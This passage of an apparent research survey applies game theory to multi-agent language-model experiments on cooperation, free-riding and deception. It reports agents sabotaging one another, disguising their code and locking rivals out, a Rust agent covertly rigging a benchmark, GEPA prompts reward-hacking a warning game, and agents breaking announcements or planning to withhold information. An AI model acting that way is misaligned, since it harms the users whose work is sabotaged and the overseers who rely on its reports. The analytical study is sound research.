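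Prosociality explains some of the results about as well as the personas do. Without personas and with payoffs hidden, all four agents chose green in 15% to 27% of tragedy runs. Personas roughly doubled that rate in most models, so they probably strengthened an existing tendency. The story and the names of the options may also have contributed. Personas also can't explain why Llama and Mistral never reached a tragedy equilibrium when they had no persona and could see the payoffs.

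Training does not always make models more cooperative. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each of seven open models: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds in games that set private gain against the common good. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, both trained versions cooperated less on average than the base model in every game with two options. In one form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, models trained on examples about 14%, and those trained further about 10%.

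With two options, a rate of 54% is close to chance, so some base models may have barely understood the game, in which case the drop may partly reflect a better grasp of the payoffs. These were also repeated games, whereas Manoranjan and Gaikwad's agents chose only once. In single decisions, Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two trained versions. Further training raised cooperation by 8.6 percentage points in a game about contributing to a shared pool and lowered it by 1.7 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

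Training can produce either pattern without a persona in the prompt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to act morally. The first mostly behaved as economic theory predicts for a selfish player, while the second behaved quite differently.

The models' inability to work out the best choice may also have lowered the equilibrium rates. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models without extended reasoning in a game where each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Selfish and generous players should both cooperate every time, but the models did so only about 60% of the time. Four independent agents with that success rate would all choose correctly in about 13% of runs.

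An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same instruction about payoffs and varying only the persona, including some openly selfish ones. If a selfish persona makes an agent pollute in a green scenario, where it loses points by polluting, then the persona explains the behaviour. If the agent refuses to pollute under every persona, prosocial training or the names of the options become more likely explanations, and using neutral option names would help to tell those two apart.

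### Personas in newer models

I know of no direct replication of the persona and payoff experiment on frontier models. The closest study is *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which ran 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with five commercial models, mostly the smaller ones in their developers' ranges. Each agent saw the payoffs, which were penalties, and was told to keep its own total low. The Chinese and Arabic prompts muddled this by asking agents to maximise a reward. Another line in the prompt said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

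The researchers also multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best choices unchanged. The table shows how much more often agents cooperated under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
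| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

If agents responded only to their penalties, all of these numbers would be near zero, as GPT-5.4 Nano's is for larger penalties. So personas can still change the choices of recent models that are shown their payoffs, but not reliably in the direction their wording suggests. At every scale, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish.

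Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect is normally one who talks to the police. In this game, that means betraying the other player, and some models may have read the persona that way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini reversed direction when only the size of the numbers changed.

Other work has found that personas have the expected effect. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a study by Sakai and others in which an agreeable personality led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The wording of the persona and the story around the game evidently matter a great deal, so a designer would have to test a persona in the actual task before relying on it.

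A persona's effect also depends on the task. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, told agents that they were very unkind, uncooperative and selfish, among other traits. In negotiations between a buyer and a seller, this cut the share that ended in a deal from 37% to 1% for GPT-4o and from 18% to 0% for DeepSeek V3.1. The agents still made offers and counteroffers at nearly the usual rate but almost never accepted one. On programming tasks, the same personas made the agents' messages much more hostile, yet three of the four models completed about as many milestones as before.

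Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code has to satisfy formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it. A deal requires an agent to accept an offer, and a disagreeable persona discourages acceptance. But a persona described as "very uncooperative" is partly an instruction, because the phrase is close to an order not to agree. A control with milder wording showed that the harsh adjectives amplified the effect.

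### Three agents with incompatible assignments

In the environmental game, the agents lost points by following their assigned roles. Anthropic studied agents that harm one another by sticking to their assignments. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python backend in a different programming language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

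The agents soon found their work being undone. With every model tested, they quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Some hid what they were doing or made their code look like another agent's. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic classified a conflict as ending by force if one agent shut the others out of the system, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some conflicts never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or remained unsettled, and some ended by passivity. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled their conflicts within two hours.

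The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. In many of the truces, agents apologised in text files or in the messages that accompany code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

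Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest application. In one episode, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and handed over the codebase, giving up the jobs their users had assigned them.

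### What game theory predicts for the language conflict

The agents had no stated payoffs, so we can use game theory to work out what they should do only by assuming what they value. In a simplified version with two agents, suppose a completed migration is worth 4 points to the agent responsible for it. If both agents yield, a human picks a language at random, which is worth 2 points to each on average. If both press on, each still has an even chance of winning, but both lose 4 points in the fight, whoever wins.

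| | B: press on | B: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A: press on** | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| **A: yield** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is the game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent presses on and the other yields. Without communication, the agents have no obvious way to decide which of them should yield. In a third equilibrium, each presses on with probability ½. Pressing on then earns ½ × (−2) + ½ × 4 = 1 on average and yielding earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, so neither agent can do better by changing how often it presses on. Both press on, and so fight, a quarter of the time.

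Communication can help even if the agents' agreements aren't binding. They could toss a coin and agree that the loser yields. The loser has no reason to break the agreement, since fighting a rival that presses on would earn it −2 instead of 0. The winner has no reason to yield either. Each agent now gets 2 on average instead of 1, and there is no fight. The tournament in Anthropic's experiment worked much like this coin toss, except that the Rust agent tried to rig the tournament.

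A truce in which both agents stand down and wait for a human is less stable, because if one stands down, the other can get 4 instead of 2 by pressing on. Such a truce needs further support, such as a human who will undo any takeover or enough time left for the betrayed agent to retaliate. It also holds if the agents care about what their users would want and not only about finishing their own migration.

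All of this assumes that each agent loses many points by fighting. If each loses only 1 point, two agents that press on get 1 each, and pressing on becomes the best response whatever the other does. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise to yield is not credible because the agent that made it would gain by breaking it. An agent that takes its instruction literally and gives no weight to the damage is in this position, so the prediction depends heavily on whether an agent counts a broken backend as a loss.

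The table also doesn't account for how quickly agents can act. If the first agent to act can easily shut out the others, spending time talking is risky, and an agent that could negotiate may still attack first. This fits Anthropic's observation that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. A truce is also harder to reach with three agents, because a single holdout can keep the conflict going.

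Anthropic's results are compatible with this account but do not test it. The experiment compared models, and no condition blocked communication or changed how much the agents had to lose by fighting. The Rust agent's search for a favourable test looks strategic, since it considered what the others would accept. The early sabotage, however, could have come from a literal reading of the assignment combined with a mistaken belief that the others were hostile. Telling the agents about one another's assignments at the start would test for the mistaken belief. Adding an instruction that the backend must stay online would test whether they fight less when they have more to lose by it.

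A designer can also prevent agents from using force against one another. These agents had enough access to lock one another out. Tighter permissions would have prevented that, but the three assignments would still have been incompatible.

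## Free-riding on costly work that helps a teammate

The web shop's verifier could try a dozen old discount codes at the checkout before approving a repair. The test takes time and tokens, and mostly benefits the shop and the rest of the team. Free-riding means skipping work that takes effort and mostly benefits others. Economists have a precise theory of when an agent gains from free-riding, and researchers have recently begun to test its predictions on language models.

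### Why sharing the output weakens effort

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied teams whose members share what they produce but cannot observe one another's effort. Moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when others cannot observe an action that takes effort.

Suppose two agents put in efforts e₁ and e₂. Their output is e₁ + e₂, an effort of e costs an agent e²/2, and each agent receives half the output. Agent 1's payoff is then

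(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2

When agent 1 adds effort, it receives half of the extra output, and the cost of adding more rises with e₁. Agent 1 therefore stops at an effort of ½ regardless of agent 2's effort, and agent 2 likewise stops at ½. The team receives all of the extra output, so the team optimum is an effort of 1 from each agent.

At the optimum, output is 2 and the two efforts cost ½ each, which leaves a surplus of 1. In equilibrium, output is 1 and the efforts cost ⅛ each, which leaves a surplus of 0.75. Each agent then gets 0.375 instead of 0.5, but neither can raise its own payoff by changing only its own effort. If both start at the optimum and one cuts its effort to ½, its own payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and its teammate's falls to 0.25.

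The loss grows with team size. With n agents and equal shares, each agent chooses an effort of 1/n, so ten agents produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5. Unequal shares do not help. If one of two agents gets 70% of the output, the efforts become 0.7 and 0.3 and the surplus drops to 0.71.

Holmstrom proved that this failure is general. As Rasmusen (1987) states the theorem, no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce them to choose the efficient efforts. When pay changes smoothly with output, an agent chooses the efficient effort only if its own pay rises by one unit for each extra unit of output. But the agents' total pay must equal the output, so it also rises by only one unit, and they cannot each receive the full unit. Fines for poor results do not solve this, because any money one agent loses goes to another, which then profits from the shortfall.

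### What closes the gap

One remedy is to give some of the output to an outsider, known as a budget breaker, when the result is poor. The lecture notes *Holmstrom (1999)* give a rule for this. In the example above, each agent receives half the output if it reaches 2, and the output minus 1 if it doesn't. If one agent slacks and output is only 1.5, each agent receives 0.5 and the outsider keeps the other 0.5. An agent that holds back now loses the full amount by which it lowers the output, so an effort of 1 is its best response. The outsider gets nothing as long as both agents work. Holmstrom saw this as a reason why firms with outside owners may do better than partnerships that share everything among the partners.

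The other standard remedy is monitoring, which can be fairly crude. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that pays out the whole output and still gets efficient effort, provided that pay can depend on something like a ranking of the members' efforts. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that a team that works together repeatedly can also sustain full effort through bonuses that its members have reason to keep paying.

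If an employer keeps part of the output, the best way to divide the rest depends on how the agents' efforts combine. Zuo (2024), in *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production*, works out two examples with two agents. In the first, the agents produce nothing unless both work, and the employer earns most by giving each agent a third of the output. In the second, either agent's effort can replace the other's, and the employer earns most by giving one agent two-thirds and the other nothing. A planner and an executor resemble the first pair, and two verifiers who check the same repair resemble the second.

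Unlike employers, developers can also credit every agent with the team's whole result, because reward in training is only a number. This gives each agent full reason to work and removes Holmstrom's gap. The gap returns when an agent bears the full burden of its work but gets credit for only part of the result.

The analysis so far describes agents that maximise the payoffs in the model. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn against assuming that language models do this. They compare a training reward to an incomplete contract, and say it leaves developers unsure what the trained agent is optimising.

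### A game of costly warnings

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a text game built around this problem, called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each of two agents has a case with four options and can see how much each option is worth. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

In the first stage, each agent can either answer an easy question about its own case, which earns 0.35, or query the other agent's case to learn which option there is unsafe, which reduces its reward by k, normally 0.10. An agent that made a query can then post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Finally, each agent picks an option in its own case and earns 0.15 if it picks the most valuable safe one. If both agents pick correctly, each also gets a team reward of 0.50.

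In one episode, agent 1 had to choose between options worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 was unsafe. Agent 2 gave up its own easy question, paid for a query and posted a warning, and agent 1 chose the option worth 8. Only agent 2 gave anything up for the warning, and it could benefit only through the team reward.

The table shows the payoffs at k = 0.10, with A's first, if agents pass on and use what they learn and always answer the easy question correctly. "Local" means answering the easy question.

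| | B: query | B: local |
|---|---|---|
| **A: query** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **A: local** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If both agents query at cost k, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − k = 0.65 − k. If A switches to local work, B's warning still helps A, but B fails its own case, so A gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 and no team reward. Mutual querying is therefore an equilibrium only if 0.65 − k is at least 0.50, so the equilibrium cutoff is k = 0.15. If both agents work locally, they get 0.35 each, so mutual querying is better for both until k = 0.30, the team crossover. Between k = 0.15 and k = 0.30, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

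A cooperative equilibrium at costs below 0.15 is consistent with Holmstrom's result. His agents can reduce their effort slightly, whereas here an agent either queries or doesn't, and one missing query forfeits the whole team reward. However, both agents working locally is an equilibrium at every cost, because a lone query earns nothing. At k = 0.10, an agent expects to gain by querying only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to query.

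Malenfant also ran a simpler version in which a script plays the partner, always queries and always uses warnings correctly. The two team rewards add up to 1, and the tested agent receives a share α of that total. A query brings the agent α and costs it k plus the 0.35 it could have earned locally, so the private boundary is

α* = 0.35 + k

An agent with a larger share gains by querying, and one with a smaller share loses. Setting α to ½ again gives the equilibrium cutoff of k = 0.15.

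### Choices with a scripted partner

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions per combination. The boundary error is the distance between α* and the share at which a model's query rate crossed 50%, averaged over nine query costs. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried more than half the time in every combination, so they have no measurable boundary.

| Model | Boundary error | Queries 0.05 below α* | Queries at α* | Queries 0.05 above α* | All queries below α* |
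|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | – | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their private payoffs almost perfectly, and the difference between their boundary errors means little. The shares tested near the boundary were 0.05 apart, and Malenfant estimated each crossing point by drawing a line between neighbouring results. This makes the estimate depend on what a model does exactly at α*, where both actions have the same payoff. Sol usually queried in these ties and Nemotron usually didn't, which accounts for both errors. A model that maximised its payoff perfectly and always queried in ties would still have an error of 0.025.

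The task was also easy, because the prompt displayed each action's payoff and an agent only had to pick the larger number. The prompt instructed the agents to follow their private payoff, so Sol's choices show a capability more than a propensity.

Fable and Opus correctly answered every question about which action would earn more points, yet in decisions where querying lost them points, Fable still queried 97.9% of the time and Opus 46.3%. In one case where a query would have reduced its reward by 0.05, Fable wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Raising Fable's share of the team reward from nothing to all of it increased its query rate by only 4.7 percentage points, so its behaviour was barely strategic by the first section's test.

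The wording may have encouraged this. One option in the game is labelled "unsafe", and the prompt required a one-line rationale that included a check on safety or format. Relabelling the option "wrong" would show how much the label contributes. Opus's behaviour is odder, because it queried in 14.8% of decisions just below the boundary but far more often when the private loss was larger. Malenfant interprets its written rationales as evidence of a safety rule that overrides the payoff when the conflict is large. The rationales are consistent with this, but nobody has tested it by changing the stakes for the other agent.

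### Autonomous play

In autonomous play, copies of the same model fill both positions and have to get through every stage themselves. The table gives query rates at four costs, each from 45 episodes.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 0.15 | k = 0.30 | k = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.9% | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 86.7% | 45.6% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9% | 35.6% | 20.0% | 24.4% |
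| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7% | 52.2% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Fable 5 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0% |

Two selfish players should stop querying above k = 0.15, the equilibrium cutoff. Sol still queried 70% of the time at k = 0.30, and its query rate fell below half only between 0.30 and 0.35. Its behaviour therefore fits the team crossover much better than the equilibrium cutoff.

At k = 0.20 with equal shares, Sol never queried in the scripted test when its partner was certain to query, but it queried 77.8% of the time in autonomous play. Fable almost always queried with the scripted partner but did so in only 1.1% of autonomous decisions. Neither model has a fixed willingness to help, and how the game presents the choice seems to affect them more than the payoffs do.

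Sol switches at roughly 0.30. An agent trying to raise the whole team's average score would switch at 0.30, and so would one that expected its partner, a copy of itself, to make the same choice. Pairing Sol with a partner it knows is a different model would help separate these explanations.

For other models, low query rates partly reflect an inability to do the task. Muse never earned the local reward at any query cost, and as the cost rose, the share of its agents whose replies were all in a valid format fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, so it wasn't switching to more profitable work. Gemma-2-2B, one of the smaller models, queried in 77.8% of cases, but only 9.2% of its agents received a correct warning and acted on it.

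Querying is riskier in larger groups because a single missing query loses the team reward. With ten agents and k = 0.10, querying raises an agent's expected reward only if the probability that all nine others query is above 90%. Opus's query rate moved in the direction theory predicts, falling from 90% in pairs to 14.7% in groups of ten. Sol's agents still queried 96% of the time, but their teams succeeded in only 68.9% of episodes. At that success rate, each agent would have received a higher average reward by working locally.

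### Success without the costly work

At the usual cost of 0.10, Muse's team success was 22.2%. Malenfant then applied GEPA, a method in which a model reads scored records of its own attempts and rewrites its prompt to do better. Team success rose to 100%, and the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The optimised prompts exploited the fact that the most valuable option in each case was the unsafe one. No single episode revealed this, but an optimiser could infer it from many scores. All three of Muse's optimised prompts told the agents to avoid the most valuable option and take the second most valuable. An agent that does this and also answers its easy question can earn 1.00 per episode, compared with 0.55 by the intended route.

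Malenfant confirmed this by freezing the prompts and changing which options were unsafe. When an option's value no longer predicted whether it was unsafe, team success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, team success fell to zero because the agents kept avoiding the most valuable option, which was now safe. With Muse's original prompt, team success was 89.1% and 100% in these two versions, so the new games were not too hard for Muse.

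GEPA found three prompts for Opus that all reached 100% in the original game. One made the agents query every time, and it still reached 100% after both changes. The other two almost never led to a query, and their scores collapsed as Muse's did.

This is reward hacking, since the score was meant to measure whether agents would make a sacrifice to warn each other. It isn't free-riding, because agents that already know which option is unsafe don't need a warning from their teammates.

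### Crediting the contribution

To prevent this shortcut, Malenfant developed CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer). GEPA still writes the candidate prompts, but CREDIT changes the cases used to test them and how credit is assigned.

For each training case, CREDIT creates versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so a rule based only on visible values cannot solve them all. It also replays each episode with the query replaced by local work. CREDIT rewards a query only if, in every version, the agent makes it and it leads to a higher score, after the deduction for querying, than the best replay without it. Training first covers querying, warning and using a warning separately, then all three together.

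Muse and Opus queried every time with CREDIT and reached 100% team success in the original game and both altered ones. The smaller OLMo-7B reached 42.2% in the original game, compared with 2.9% under GEPA alone, and often failed to use the warnings it received.

The credit rule may not explain all of this. An agent without a warning sometimes guesses correctly, and in that version a query does no better than the replay. For this reason, all three of Opus's prompts earned zero credit in the final validation, so the look-alike cases and the staged training probably contributed more than the credit rule.

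CREDIT can also teach agents to query for information they do not need. In the game where the least valuable option was unsafe, an agent could take the top option without querying, but Muse and Opus still queried every time. Queries improved on the best replay in only 7.3% of cases for Muse and in none for Opus. CREDIT also requires a designer who knows the hidden facts and can replay an episode with them changed, which is much easier in a generated game than when repairing a live checkout.

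### Public goods and reasoning models

Malenfant's game separates finding a fact from passing it on and using it, while public goods games reduce the problem to a single contribution. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of such a game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents, so each contributed token returned 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its contributor. In a single round, each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, although all would gain if everyone contributed everything.

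The agents could also join a group whose members had extra tokens for sanctions. A member could spend one token to add one to another member's payoff or take three away. Because sanctioning used up a member's own tokens and mostly benefited others, agents could free-ride on others' sanctioning as well as on their contributions.

The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents gave five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models gave less, averaging 9.2 tokens for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini. The o1-mini agents gave five or fewer in 69% of cases, and one explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

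Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to free-ride, but their data are mixed. A third reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning effort, giving 9.3 tokens on the low setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini on high come from a single run each. The models also differed in many ways besides reasoning, so differences in training could explain the gap between them.

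These experiments date from early 2025, and newer results do not support a simple rule either. Sol can calculate its private payoff, but it queried almost every time in autonomous play when each query reduced that payoff only slightly. Malenfant describes a study by Kirshner and others in which more deliberation brought models closer to equilibrium in a game about contracts and hidden effort. More reasoning may help a model find the selfish choice, but whether the model makes that choice seems to depend on its training and on how the prompt states the goal.

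Even one uncooperative agent can do a lot of damage to a group. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups that shared a limited resource. Cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds, while groups with uncooperative behaviour could collapse within one to seven rounds. The study generated this behaviour deliberately, so it shows how fragile such groups can be but does not measure how often agents defect spontaneously.

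### Lazy agents in jointly trained teams

An agent can stop contributing even when free-riding would gain it nothing. *ReMA* (2025) trains a team of two, in which a meta-thinking agent plans and guides and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same model weights with different role prompts, and the only reward is for the team's final answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning agent became "lazy" during this training, often copying or summarising its partner's messages and sometimes leaving its own message blank.

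To measure this, the researchers hid one agent's message from the model's attention and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than its partner.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a loss of three problems. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised it to 75.6%, a gain of six. These differences are too small to show much about how laziness affects accuracy, and the loss of influence is the stronger finding.

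Zhang and colleagues attribute the lazy agent's behaviour to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and one in four. Each turn counts for ½ in the first and ¼ in the second, so training reinforces the shorter conversation more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to have fewer turns. Holmstrom's theory does not explain the behaviour, because each agent received credit for the whole result and lost nothing by working, so neither could gain by leaving the effort to the other.

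This argument is incomplete. The same division makes training penalise short failed conversations more heavily than long ones, although Zhang and colleagues claim the penalty is milder. The bias towards short conversations should therefore appear only among successful ones. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so something else must contribute.

The remaining cause may resemble that of the decomposer described earlier, which learned to put answers into its questions. Rewarding only the final answer does not encourage agents to preserve the division of labour, so one agent can take over the work while the other contributes less and less. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward messages that influence what follows, and average over similar messages to estimate that influence more steadily. But a confident mistake can also be influential, so this reward has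 to be combined with one for correct answers, as their method does.

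## Withholding and misreporting information between roles

Suppose the web shop's executor tries an old discount code, sees it fail, and then reports to the verifier, which cannot run anything itself. If the executor writes "old codes work", the statement is false. If it writes "every test in the suite passes", that may be true, because the suite has no test for old codes, but leaving out the failure is misleading. The executor may also leave the failure out because it assumed it had mistyped the code and did not see that the result mattered. In all three cases, the verifier wrongly believes that old codes work.

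An agent can make a false statement without lying. The executor might write that old codes work without having tried one, simply because repair reports usually contain such a sentence. This is confabulation, a plausible claim made without evidence. Similarly, withholding information misleads a receiver only if the receiver had reason to expect it. By the test in the first section, a misreport is strategic if it depends on what the sender gains from the receiver's mistake.

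### What cheap-talk theory predicts

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not reduce the sender's payoff, it commits nobody to anything, and the receiver cannot check it. In the classic analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the executor observes the risk of its change, a number r that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The verifier chooses how much checking to do, on the same scale. The verifier's ideal amount is r, and the executor's is lower by b because checks delay its work. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the actual amount and its ideal.

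If b = 0, the executor can report the risk r exactly and the verifier can believe it, and neither gains by doing anything else. If b = 0.1, the executor would gain by understating the risk to a verifier that trusts its reports. For example, if the risk were 0.6, the executor would report 0.5 to get exactly the amount of checking it wants.

The verifier can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the executor says "low" when the risk r is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The verifier then responds with the average risk in that range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". When r is exactly 0.7, the executor wants a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers "low" when r is below 0.7 and "high" when r is above, so it never gains by using the wrong word.

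Communication can be more informative when the two agents' interests are closer. In this example, an equilibrium with N distinct messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. This allows at most two messages when b = 0.1, three when b = 0.05 and seven when b = 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, the executor can't tell the verifier anything useful.

However much the two agents' interests differ, and even when they are identical (b = 0), there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the executor's messages are unrelated to the risk and the verifier ignores them. Neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Identical interests therefore make full honesty possible but do not guarantee it. The theory predicts how much the verifier learns, not how many of the executor's statements are false. If both agents know that "low" covers every risk up to 0.7, an executor that says "low"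 when the risk is 0.65 does not mislead the verifier.

### Announcements that nobody believes

*When Agents Lie* (2026) shows why this difference matters, using an experiment with repeated games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Shi (2026) describes the experiment in more detail in *The Structure of Deception*.

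When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. The paper attributes this range to a single model, but Shi's figures run from 0% to 61.9% for Claude and 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama. Where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans.

One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which each player orders a cheap or an expensive meal and the group splits the bill equally. The expensive meal gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others order. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements and earned exactly the equilibrium payoff of 2 points, much as they would have if everyone had ignored the announcements. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 with Claude, both models began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the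 fourth round, they announced the expensive meal truthfully, so the rate of broken announcements fell from about 90% to zero while the orders and payoffs stayed the same.

False announcements did harm when a receiver acted on them. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent. It earned even less (−0.10) when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the sender and receiver interpret messages the same way, but different models in a team may not.

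### The strategic-silence study

Agents that must make an announcement can deceive only by making it false or misleading. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues allow agents to stay silent. Four GPT-5.4 agents scout for a settlement that uses one unit of food and one of water per round and dies if either runs out. Each scout sees only its current region. In each of ten rounds, it writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers, deposits supplies or stays put.

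In the aligned condition, all four scouts had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In the competitive condition, each had to finish with more resources than any other scout. The mixed condition had two aligned scouts, one competitive scout and one that had to visit every region. Playing 50 games per condition gave 6,000 agent-rounds, each of which records one agent's behaviour in one round.

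| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of classifiable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with impulsive deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |

In the top row, the scouts with a common goal were counted as deceiving most, which seems to contradict cheap-talk theory, but the result depends on how deception was measured. A program compared each report with a log of what the sender itself had seen. Any claim about a region the sender had never visited counted as fabrication, even if it was true. If one scout found five units of gold in the mines and told a second scout who had never been there, the second scout was counted as fabricating when it passed the news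 on.

Shi defends this rule because the second scout presents hearsay as its own observation, and scouts were instructed to report what they had observed. Still, scouts on a cooperative team should pass on news, and those that talk more have more news to pass on. The rules were also strict about vagueness, counting "some food" as a distortion if the scout had seen five units. They were lenient about omissions, which counted as deceptive only if the scout claimed that nothing notable had happened. A scout that mentioned food but left out an approaching drought was therefore not counted as deceptive.

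Shi and colleagues also report deception per opportunity, which is the number of deceptive messages divided by the number of agent-rounds. The gap is wider on this measure, with aligned scouts sending almost three times as many deceptive messages per agent-round as competitive scouts. Most of that gap comes from the aligned scouts sending twice as many messages overall, since a scout that sends no message in a round is counted as honest for that round.

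The last two rows of the table correct for this. A separate run of GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, compared each scout's private plan with what the scout then did. It classed deception as planned if the scout deceived in the way its plan intended, which included planning to withhold something and then keeping quiet. It classed deceptive messages without a matching plan as impulsive. The two rows add up to 24.85% for aligned scouts, 22.35% for mixed groups and 30.80% for competitive scouts, so competitive scouts now have the highest total. In 92.9% of their rounds of planned deception, competitive scouts sent no deceptive message. This planned withholding occurred in about 23% of all competitive agent-rounds and 3% of aligned ones.

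These results are consistent with the theory. Competitive scouts said less and hid more, which is roughly what diverging interests should produce. Even the aligned scouts did not have identical interests, because every scout was told in its prompt that the survivors would be ranked by how much gold they held. Most of the aligned scouts' false reports were also unplanned, and Shi reads them as confabulation under uncertainty. Scouts could look back over only the last two rounds, so a scout reporting on a region it had left earlier may have had to guess. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold during a game in all three conditions. Shi links the rise to growing scarcity, but notes that the events also changed and the end of the game drew nearer over the same period.

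The evidence of planned silence is weaker because the template for the private plan asked for "your strategy, including what you will/won't share", which invites a scout to think of something to withhold. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Every scout got the same template, so it can't explain why competitive scouts planned to withhold information much more often. But some of what they withheld, such as the contents of their own inventory, may have been information nobody expected them to share.

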